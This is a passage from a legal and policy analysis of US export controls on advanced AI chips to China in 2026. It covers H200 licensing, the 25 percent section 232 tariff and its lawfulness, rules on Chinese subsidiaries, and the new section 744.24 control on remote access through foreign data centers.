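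The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list does not itself prevent BIS from granting a license, and the January rule uses the EAR's separate definition of a military end user. BIS can therefore approve a sale to Alibaba without contradicting its own rule, but it has to accept Alibaba's promise to keep these chips away from military work, which is one of the promises BIS is least able to check.

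The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be fronts for chip smuggling. It did not say in its announcement whether BIS approved those requests. Some lawmakers want Congress to review such licenses before they take effect.

Far fewer chips have reached China than BIS approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the released records mark their entries "Approved, not shipped". On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

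Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware blamed delays at BIS, which had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Slow processing may explain why nothing had shipped by February, but BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by the end of May, so processing delays can't explain the lack of shipments in July.

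China's own import controls are a better explanation. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement fits poorly with the January rule, under which BIS applied a presumption of denial to H200s for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under the EAR.

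### Approvals for trusted recipients

BIS can also vet a foreign company once and designate it a validated end user, which may receive specified items without individual licenses. BIS created the program in 2007 for companies in China and India and extended it to data centers elsewhere in October 2024. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an approved data center must meet physical and cybersecurity standards in advance, and American exporters can then ship to it under one general authorization. The company must also accept inspections by US officials and keep records, including inventory logs.

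The agencies must agree unanimously to approve a validated end user but can remove one by majority vote. They can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove it, so in both cases restricting a company takes fewer votes than easing restrictions on it.

Approval can also end for reasons largely unrelated to the company's conduct. Samsung and SK Hynix had used the program to supply their chip factories in China with American equipment. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw their status at the end of the year. It then gave them annual licenses instead, which let the factories keep operating but required the companies to reapply each year.

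In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule revised the authorizations for data centers and set baseline security obligations that were due to begin a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, but this does not by itself end the data center program, which BIS created a few months before the rule.

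Advanced chips need a license to go to the United Arab Emirates because the country is in group D:4. The US government has relied on licenses for named companies and limited quantities. Microsoft said the Commerce Department licensed it in September 2025 to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s to its data centers in the Emirates. In November 2025, the department authorized G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

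American officials had worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, and G42 had promised to cut them. The Commerce Department made the authorizations for G42 and Humain conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Unlike validated end user status, an authorization for a fixed quantity requires the buyer to seek permission again when it wants more chips. BIS can then review how the buyer has used the first batch, but this creates more work for its licensing staff and less certainty for a company planning a large data center.

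## Whether the government may charge for chip exports

When President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, he announced that the government would receive 25 percent, but the Congressional Research Service notes that he did not specify 25 percent of what. The administration structured the charge as a tariff on chips entering the United States. Congress has banned fees for export license applications and the Constitution bans taxes on exports, so the charge may be lawful only if it really is a tariff on imports.

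### The 15 percent share of H20 revenue

Before the H200 charge, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including Nvidia's H20, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

The government had traditionally charged nothing for a license. Peter Harrell, a former White House official, told Connecticut Public (2025) that officials had considered only whether a sale would harm national security or could help American industry without doing so. He worried that taking a share of the revenue would change their incentives. Members of both parties raised similar concerns. Fortune (2025) quoted John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, warning against a precedent that rewards the government for licensing sales that improve China's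 AI. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee".

Nvidia, which had shipped few of the chips, says it never paid. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators under oath on December 2, 2026 that the administration had expressed an "intent or expectation" of payment. He said he had refused because no statute or regulation required it. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Teter cited both ECRA's ban on fees and the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

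Teter was probably right about the law. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the February 2026 decision that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, the Supreme Court stressed that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress and none of it to the executive branch. Because no statute authorized the 15 percent charge, the government would have had to call the payment voluntary, which is hard to argue when a company pays it to get a license.

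### How the 25 percent charge works

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers on December 1, 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds from the H200. Huang offered 15 percent, and they settled on 25 percent. According to Cameron, Huang described a licensing mechanism that let Nvidia ship the chips in return for payment.

The administration carried out the deal through two measures that took effect on January 15, 2026. The first is the BIS rule that moved the H200 to case-by-case review and requires Nvidia to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for testing before sending them to China. The second, Proclamation 11,002, imposes a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States. Trump issued it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to be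 a threat to national security.

The proclamation, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), covers two narrow bands of performance:

| Band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 2 | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

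The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the same two chips as examples. The tariff does not apply to Nvidia's much more powerful B300, which falls outside both bands, or to the H100, whose memory is too slow for the first band. An H100 could therefore qualify for case-by-case review and go to China without anyone paying the tariff.

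The proclamation also exempts chips for many uses in the United States, including large data centers, research, startups, consumer products and government. A data center counts only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Suppose that a shipment of H200s is worth $100 million:

| Where the chips are made | Where they are going | Tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | China, after testing in the United States | $25 million |
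| Taiwan | A 200-megawatt AI data center in Texas | None |
| Taiwan | A bank's 20-megawatt data center in Ohio | $25 million, unless another exemption applies |
| Arizona | China | None |

The tariff depends on the chips' customs value, which is usually based on the price in the sale that brought them to the United States. If Nvidia then sold the first shipment to Tencent for $150 million, the government would receive about 17 percent of the revenue instead of 25.

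Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Pillsbury (2026) points out that customs law also allows duty-free entry for testing if the importer posts a bond and re-exports the goods in time, and the proclamation appears to leave this option open. Customs officials could object that most of the chips do not enter for testing, because the laboratory tests only a sample. A company might also worry that using the bond would hurt its chances of getting its next license, but if BIS refused a license for that reason, the tariff would look much more like a fee for exporting.

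### Does the tariff "adjust the imports"?

Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product so that they no longer threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging license fees on imported oil. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court contrasted section 232 with IEEPA because section 232 refers to duties. A President can therefore impose tariffs under section 232, but a challenger could argue that this one goes beyond it:

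1. A tariff under section 232 must address the threat that the Commerce Department found.
2. The department found that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign suppliers.
3. Chips that enter for testing and then go to China do not add to that dependence, because no American will use them.
4. The proclamation exempts most of the chips that Americans will use.
5. The tariff therefore raises money from sales to China without addressing the threat.

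The third and fourth steps are strong. The chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it, so the government has created the imports it taxes. The timing also helps the challenger, since Trump announced the H200 deal two weeks before the Commerce Department sent him its report.

The government would mainly dispute the first and last steps. Section 232 lets the President take the action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports, wording the Supreme Court described as "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". The tariff may address American dependence on foreign factories by giving Nvidia a reason to make its chips for China in Arizona. It also appears to cover some chips for American use, such as the bank's.

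The proclamation also argues that imports of AI chips threaten security when they do not help build the American technology supply chain. Chips bound for China do not help build it, but this is weak support for the tariff because a chip can fail to help American industry without threatening security.

Both sides can cite *Algonquin*. The Court upheld President Ford's oil fees but warned that section 232 does not authorize every action with a remote effect on imports, and in *Learning Resources* it declined to extend *Algonquin*. Ford's fees were meant to reduce imports, whereas the chip tariff raises revenue only if the imports continue. The government probably still has the better chance on this question because courts have traditionally deferred to Presidents on section 232, although the Congressional Research Service notes that *Loper Bright* may weaken that deference.

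### Is the tariff a forbidden license fee?

Section 4815(c) of ECRA bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. No court appears to have ruled on what this means.

A challenger would have to show that the tariff is a fee and that it is connected to an application. The charge's name shouldn't determine whether it is a fee, because the government could then escape the ban by collecting the same money under a different statute. As for the connection, the Congressional Research Service considers it arguable that "in connection with" covers such a tariff. The tariff and the license policy took effect on the same day and concern the same two chips. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) called the tariff largely a condition for sending Nvidia's chips to China.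 Huang's testimony that he negotiated the rate in exchange for permission to sell is better evidence, because he was one of the two people who made the deal.

The government's best answer relies on the rest of the sentence. Submission, processing and consideration are all steps in handling an application, so Congress may have meant only to stop BIS from charging for that work. Nvidia owes the tariff when the chips arrive in the United States, not when it applies for a license, and owes it even if BIS later refuses to let the chips leave. H200s made in Arizona would also need a license, but Nvidia would pay no tariff on them.

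This question is harder to decide than the first. The government's reading fits the text well, but it would let officials demand any sum for a license as long as they collected it outside the licensing process. A court would probably ask whether BIS would approve an application from a company that had found a lawful way to avoid the tariff. If not, the government would have difficulty arguing that the payment was unconnected to the agency's consideration of the license.

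Section 4821 rules out ordinary review, so a challenger who sued BIS over the fee would need to identify a clear and mandatory prohibition. FedEx lacked one, but this challenger could cite the clear language "no fee may be charged." It is uncertain whether that language covers a tariff.

### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution's Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The objection based on this clause is the most serious of the three because, if the charge is an export tax, no statute can authorize it.

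The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), it struck down a stamp tax on bills of lading for exports, because every shipment needs such a document. It also struck down taxes on insurance for export shipments in 1915 and again in *United States v. IBM* (1996). But in *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), it upheld an income tax on a company that mainly exported, since other companies paid the same tax. Congress may therefore impose a general tax that affects exporters, but it may not tax goods on their way out of the country or because someone intends to export them.

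A challenger would compare the tariff to the tax on bills of lading. Under the new policy, BIS requires a Taiwanese H200 to enter the United States before it is exported to China, and the government taxes that entry. The first two shipments in the example contain identical chips from the same factory, but the tariff applies only to the one bound for China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as covering chips "not intended for use in the United States". Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) says it applies to chips imported for re-export.

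The government would reply that Customs collects the money on arrival and would keep it even if the chips never left. Importers have no constitutional right to a refund of duties (known as drawback) when they re-export goods, and earlier section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminum also excluded it. A bank in Ohio pays the tariff on chips it imports although it exports nothing, while Nvidia would pay nothing on chips it made in Arizona and sold to China, which are the most obvious case of articles "exported from any State". The government could also argue that Taiwanese chips passing through the United States are not a State's exports, but it would then have to explain why BIS treats them as exports from the United States when it licenses them.

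*Learning Resources* gives the challenger limited help. The Supreme Court cited the Constitution's express ban on taxing exports to show that IEEPA's power to "regulate" trade could not include a power to tax. It did not consider when an import tariff becomes an export tax.

The government could also defend a charge on chip exports as a user fee, which the Export Clause allows. A user fee pays for a government service and roughly matches how much of the service the exporter uses. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Supreme Court allowed a charge for stamps on packages of tobacco for export. The stamps showed that the tobacco was exempt from a domestic tax, and their price did not depend on the tobacco's value. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbor charge on exports, set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value, because value was a poor measure of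 how much an exporter used a port.

The chip tariff also depends on value, and its rate is 200 times as high. The tariff on a $200 million shipment is twice the tariff on a $100 million shipment, even if the government does the same work for both. An outside laboratory does the testing, so the testing is not a government service. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does not appear to have claimed that the tariff is a user fee. That claim would be risky because the fee would most plausibly be for reviewing the license, and section 4815(c) prohibits the government from charging for that.

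The Export Clause is probably the challenger's best argument. The justices have repeatedly judged taxes by their effect on exporting rather than their form, and almost everyone who has described this tariff, including Huang, has treated it as the price of selling to China. The bank's shipment is the main difficulty for this argument. If Customs collects the tariff on many chips that stay in the United States, the charge will look more like the general taxes the Court has upheld.

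### Why no court may decide

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD would have standing if they paid the tariff. Under *Learning Resources*, their suit would belong in the Court of International Trade, because the proclamation changed the national tariff schedule.

But they have little reason to sue. As the Congressional Research Service points out, if a court struck down the charge, the government could refuse the licenses. Nvidia would then save $25 million on the shipment in the example but lose a $150 million sale. Huang told lawmakers that the chance to take part in the Chinese market was "a big gift". A company that had given up on China would have less to lose by suing for a refund, though it would generally have to do so within two years.

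There may also be little money to fight over so far, since very few H200s had reached China by July.

Other opponents would struggle to show an injury. A member of Congress or a taxpayer who thinks the deal endangers national security has not personally paid anything. A Chinese buyer might pay a higher price because of the tariff, but it wants the licenses as much as Nvidia does.

The bank in Ohio could be a better plaintiff if it imported its own chips. It would owe the tariff and have no export license to lose, much like the small businesses that challenged the IEEPA tariffs. It could argue that the tariff exceeds what section 232 allows, but not that it had paid a license fee or an export tax, because its chips would stay in Ohio. Its lawsuit would also help the government by proving that the tariff applies to chips for American use.

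The one known lawsuit about the arrangements is unlikely to settle any of the three questions. Montgomery (2026), in *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*, reports that two Nvidia stockholders sued the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements to pay the government. They asked only to see company records, so winning would not cancel the charge. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. Teter's testimony that Nvidia paid nothing on the H20 may already have answered part of what the stockholders wanted to know.

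Congress could resolve the two statutory questions by amending section 232 or ECRA to permit or forbid such charges. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licenses to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved each license by law.

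## Foreign subsidiaries and remote access to chips

The licenses and tariffs for the H200 apply to chips going to China. A Chinese company can also use chips elsewhere. It can set up a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy them, or rent computing over the internet from a Malaysian data center. BIS has required licenses for sales to such subsidiaries since 2023, but it had no general rule on renting until November 2026.

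### Why renting a chip is not an export

Suppose an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Johor, Malaysia. She uploads a program and a large text dataset, trains a model for six weeks and downloads its weights. ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of commodities, software and technology. The chips in the server are commodities, but they have stayed in Johor. The engineer has received computing, which is a service. BIS can't easily call this a release of technology either, because she has learned nothing about how to design or make the chips.

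For years, BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that a company was not exporting a program by letting foreigners use it on its American server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

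Congress has controlled services in the Arms Export Control Act, which covers "defense services". An American who trains a foreign army to use a weapon may therefore need a license even if she ships nothing. ECRA has no general equivalent. Its power over US persons comes closest, but is limited to a closed list of activities and does not cover a Malaysian company that rents out servers.

BIS could still regulate the export of chips to the data center. In May 2025, it warned sellers that they might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use advanced chips to train models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few sales would need a license on these grounds, because chip sellers rarely know what a cloud provider's customers will use their models for.

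### The headquarters rule

A sale to a foreign subsidiary fits ECRA's definitions better than remote access does, because someone ships a chip. At first, the license requirement for advanced chips depended mainly on their destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in an unrestricted country could often buy them without a license. From November 17, 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR required a license for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyers themselves were located. BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating elsewhere.

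The license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is incorporated. This matters because Alibaba and many other Chinese technology companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. There is also no minimum quantity, so unless an exception applies, a seller needs a license to send even a single H100 to a foreign subsidiary of a company headquartered in China.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split this requirement in two. The requirement for the less powerful chips in 3A090.b stayed in section 744.23, while BIS merged the one for the more powerful chips in 3A090.a into the new worldwide license requirement in section 742.6. This made sense at the time because a worldwide requirement also covered Chinese subsidiaries. But after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the requirement was clearer for the less powerful chips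 than for the more powerful ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, says the license requirement for the stronger chips still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS's promise not to enforce section 742.6 covered only buyers without a headquarters or parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, so BIS was still enforcing that section against other buyers.

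In the guidance, BIS also told "bona fide" data center operators that they didn't have to stop using or servicing their chips until further notice. Operators might otherwise have worried about General Prohibition Ten. BIS did not define "bona fide" and gave sellers no similar assurance. It referred readers to the procedure for disclosing their own violations.

### Whether earlier sales broke the law

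Critics took the guidance as an admission that BIS had let illegal sales go ahead. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, infers this from the permission to keep using chips. It adds that orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, had surged over the previous year. It calls for Congress to investigate and for the Commerce Department to start cutting Chinese firms off from the chips.

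The inference from the guidance is reasonable, since BIS would have had little reason to reassure operators if it thought every sale had been lawful. The surge in orders is weaker evidence because American cloud companies were also building in the region, and FDD concedes that the number of chips sold to Chinese subsidiaries is unclear. FDD also calls the sales illicit, but they would have been legal if, as it claims, Commerce had created a loophole by suspending the controls.

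Lawyers who advise exporters put more weight on the confusion. Crowell & Moring wrote that the guidance closed an ambiguity left by the Diffusion Rule's rollback. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce the rule. In the 2026 guidance, BIS described that announcement more narrowly, as covering the rule's "new compliance requirements". A seller relying on the 2025 statement could have believed that BIS had suspended all of section 742.6.

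On May 12, 2026, GAO found that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the policy could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect the decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. However, the decision weakens the sellers' case because, if the policy never took legal effect, it could not have suspended the license requirement.

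BIS probably has the better reading of the regulations, but the confusion should still help sellers. Criminal liability requires a willful violation, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a company that relied on BIS's press release. Commerce maintains that it can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, as FedEx found. In a civil case, the confusion might therefore only reduce the penalty. Crowell & Moring advised companies that may have made such sales to consider disclosing them.

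### The 50 percent affiliates rule

In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to address a different problem with subsidiaries. BIS explained in the rule that the Entity List restricts transactions in which a listed entity is a party. It had traditionally treated a legally separate subsidiary as unlisted unless it named the subsidiary too, so a listed company could keep buying through a new subsidiary.

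The affiliates rule extended the restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a Malaysian data center operator and another owned 25 percent, the rule would apply because their combined share would be 55 percent. The seller might then need a license even for office computers. The headquarters rule covers only advanced computing items, but it applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries whether or not their owners are on any list.

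The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the affiliates rule on September 30, 2025, but it was in force for about six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it from November 10 as part of the trade truce in which China suspended its rare earth measure. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS has extended it through January 10, 2027. The rule will return after that unless BIS acts again. During the suspension, the headquarters rule remains in force, and a seller dealing with a listed company's subsidiary still has to consider whether the goods are really for the listed company.

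### The control on data centers in section 744.24

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the chips that provide it. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a license if it knows that advanced chips or servers will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country, whether the companies' access is direct or indirect. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters requirement and reviews license applications case by case.

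"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 200 of its B300s, which fit in 25 ordinary eight-chip servers. As chips get faster, a tenant will reach the threshold with fewer of them unless BIS raises it.

BIS limits how much computing power a tenant can use at once but not the total over time. A tenant with 760 H100s could therefore still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, in about five months. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than four years, even at full speed, so the threshold makes training the largest models impractical.

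#### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips among several buildings, so BIS adds up the computing power that such tenants receive across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

If an operator provides a Chinese tenant with 500 H100s in Johor and 500 at a linked site in Singapore, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the control applies. If the tenant instead rents the same chips from two unconnected operators, each provides 7.9 million TPP and stays below the threshold. The tenant would find it hard to train one large model across the two sites but could easily run a finished model at both.

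It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to unrelated Chinese tenants. BIS's summary refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator will count the tenants' computing power together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how to count toward it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

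#### What the seller must know

The control applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids learning the facts. BIS also expects sellers and data centers to investigate their customers, including anyone in Macau or a D:5 country who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

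A seller who asks sensible questions and receives a false but believable answer would probably not need a license under section 744.24. If the operator's main customer is a new company with no employees and a very large budget, the seller would have to ask more questions.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online store uses to suggest products. It says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models. An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see which programs its customers are running, so it may have to rely on their promises.

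#### Later changes and existing services

The control also applies to changes in use after the original sale. If an operator buys chips for Malaysian customers and later wants to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, it would need a license even though no chip moves, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies whether or not the operator took part in the original export.

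Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule was published have 90 days from its effective date to obtain a license. The deadline is February 17, 2027, about a month after the comment period ends. BIS says those that continue the service without a license may "face future export restrictions".

### The license requirement for five countries

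Section 744.24 works only if the seller can find out who the tenants are. The other main part of the rule is easier to apply because it depends on the destination country. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present an above-normal risk of diversion. US officials already suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips.

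The requirement does not apply to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the seller reports the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the reports are monthly. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data center in Johor without an individual license, but a Malaysian competitor there would need one.

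The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS can therefore extend the requirement to another country if chip smugglers or Chinese tenants move there, though it may take time to notice the move.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor orders 1,000 H100s from a seller in Texas and plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company that wants to train a chatbot. The seller needs a license both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because section 744.24 applies when the tenant will have access to about 12.6 million TPP. If the tenant rents only 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, section 744.24 no longer applies, but the seller still needs a license for Malaysia, and BIS can ask about the tenant before granting it.

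The result is different if an American company or the Chinese company itself buys the chips:

| Who receives the chips in Malaysia, and for whom | License for the country | License for the buyer's parent | License for the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, Malaysian tenant | Yes | No | No |
| Malaysian operator, Chinese tenant with 800 H100s | Yes | No | Yes |
| American operator, Chinese tenant with 700 H100s | No | No | No |
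| American operator, Chinese tenant with 800 H100s | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, one H100 for itself | Yes | Yes | No |

The American exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so section 744.24 still applies to an American operator with a large Chinese tenant. Below the threshold, a Chinese company can rent 700 H100s from an American operator in Johor without anyone needing a license for the chips, although the Chinese company's own subsidiary would need a license to receive even one.

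BIS also reviews applications for rented chips more leniently. In January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for H200s going to Chinese companies' data centers abroad, but it reviews rental applications case by case under section 744.24. The difference makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a tenant who turns out to work for the Chinese military, while BIS has no easy way to retrieve a chip from a subsidiary that owns it.

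Real arrangements can involve more parties. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. In an arrangement like this, the chip seller might deal only with the company running the servers, and the building's owner might supply little more than space and power. Because section 744.24 covers indirect access, adding an intermediary would not avoid the license requirement, but it would make the real user harder to find.

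### Whether ECRA supports the rule

BIS's legal basis is strongest when it controls new shipments. Sending a chip from Texas to Johor is an export, and the EAR have long restricted ordinary goods because of what a buyer will do with them. Section 4813(a)(2) requires the Secretary to list end uses that threaten national security. An opponent could object that BIS is indirectly controlling a service that it had twice said was outside the EAR. BIS can reply that it does not require a license for the service itself. The tenant in Shanghai needs no permission to log in, and an operator whose chips are not subject to the EAR can rent them to anyone.

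A later change of use is a harder case. A new end use counts as an in-country transfer, so BIS can argue that an operator makes such a transfer when it starts renting 800 chips to a Chinese company. The operator could answer that it still uses the chips to sell computing and has only changed customers.

BIS would have trouble treating the tenant as a new end user. The EAR describe an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a cloud tenant doesn't receive the chips. Treating tenants as new end users would also turn every large cloud contract into a transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions. BIS's case therefore depends on treating access above the threshold as a distinct end use. That reading is plausible, but the term "end use" was not written with cloud computing in mind.

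The 90-day provision has the weakest legal basis. If an operator began renting to a Chinese company in 2025 and continues on the same terms, no chip moves and neither the use nor the user changes, so it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer that needs a license. This may explain why BIS threatens future restrictions instead of saying that continued service violates the EAR. BIS has broad discretion to refuse the operator's next license without proving that the existing service is illegal.

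Morrison Foerster also says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Any claim that such access generally required a license before November 2026 would conflict with the two advisory opinions and be hard to reconcile with BIS's description of section 744.24 as a new control.

These objections may never reach a judge. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS cited ECRA to issue the rule without first taking comments. Section 4821 rules out an ordinary lawsuit over the rule, and an ultra vires claim would probably fail too, because ECRA does not clearly forbid BIS to consider how a buyer will rent out its chips. The operator, like the American engineer, would have a better chance as a defendant in a criminal case, where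 the court would have to decide what an in-country transfer is.

### Chips that are already abroad

The rule can do much less about chips that operators already have. BIS knows where exporters said they were sending the chips, but it has no routine record of who rents them. Its agents cannot inspect a Malaysian data center without Malaysia's cooperation, and they would also need the operator's customer records to identify the renters.

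BIS's main leverage is the operator's need for more chips. An operator planning to buy B300s next year has good reason to apply for a license or drop a Chinese tenant now. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to do either, though BIS could put it on the Entity List and cut off replacement parts and software updates. BIS will also have less leverage if Chinese-made chips become good enough for the tenants. However, BIS presumes that Huawei's chips also violate US export controls.

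Business pressure may matter more than inspections in getting data center owners to comply with US law. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are reassessing Malaysian data center projects, some of which depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. A bank that has financed a new data center may insist that the owner comply, because an owner who can't buy chips may be unable to repay the loan. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani also said on November 18 that Malaysian operators should comply, according to AsiaOne.

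For Chinese subsidiaries that bought chips between May 2025 and May 2026, the rule may conflict with the May guidance, which let bona fide operators keep using their chips until further notice. A subsidiary that has more than about 760 H100s and uses them for its parent may now need a license under the 90-day provision. BIS could treat the November rule as that further notice, but neither the guidance nor the summary of the November rule explains how the two interact.

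### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by giving BIS power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to add remote access by foreign persons to the activities the President can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December.

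With this power, BIS would no longer have to find a shipment or a change of use before requiring a license. It could restrict a service that began years ago or make the operator apply for a license when a Chinese customer signs up. Opponents of the November rule can cite the bill as evidence that ECRA does not already cover remote access. But courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and lawmakers sometimes write a new statute just to settle a doubtful point.

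The bill would make the biggest difference inside the United States. When an American operator buys 800 H100s for a data center in Virginia, the sale is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer, so section 744.24 does not apply even if the operator plans to rent every chip to a company in Shanghai. Unless another restriction applied, the operator could rent that company the same computing power that would require a license in Johor.

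## Export records and the missing domestic inventory

When the operator in Virginia buys its 800 H100s, the EAR don't require anyone to report them to the government. The United States has no domestic inventory, meaning a government record of which controlled chips are in the country, where they are and who holds them. Companies file and keep many records about chips that leave, but these describe past shipments, and BIS cannot use them to work out how many chips a buyer has today.

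### The records an export creates

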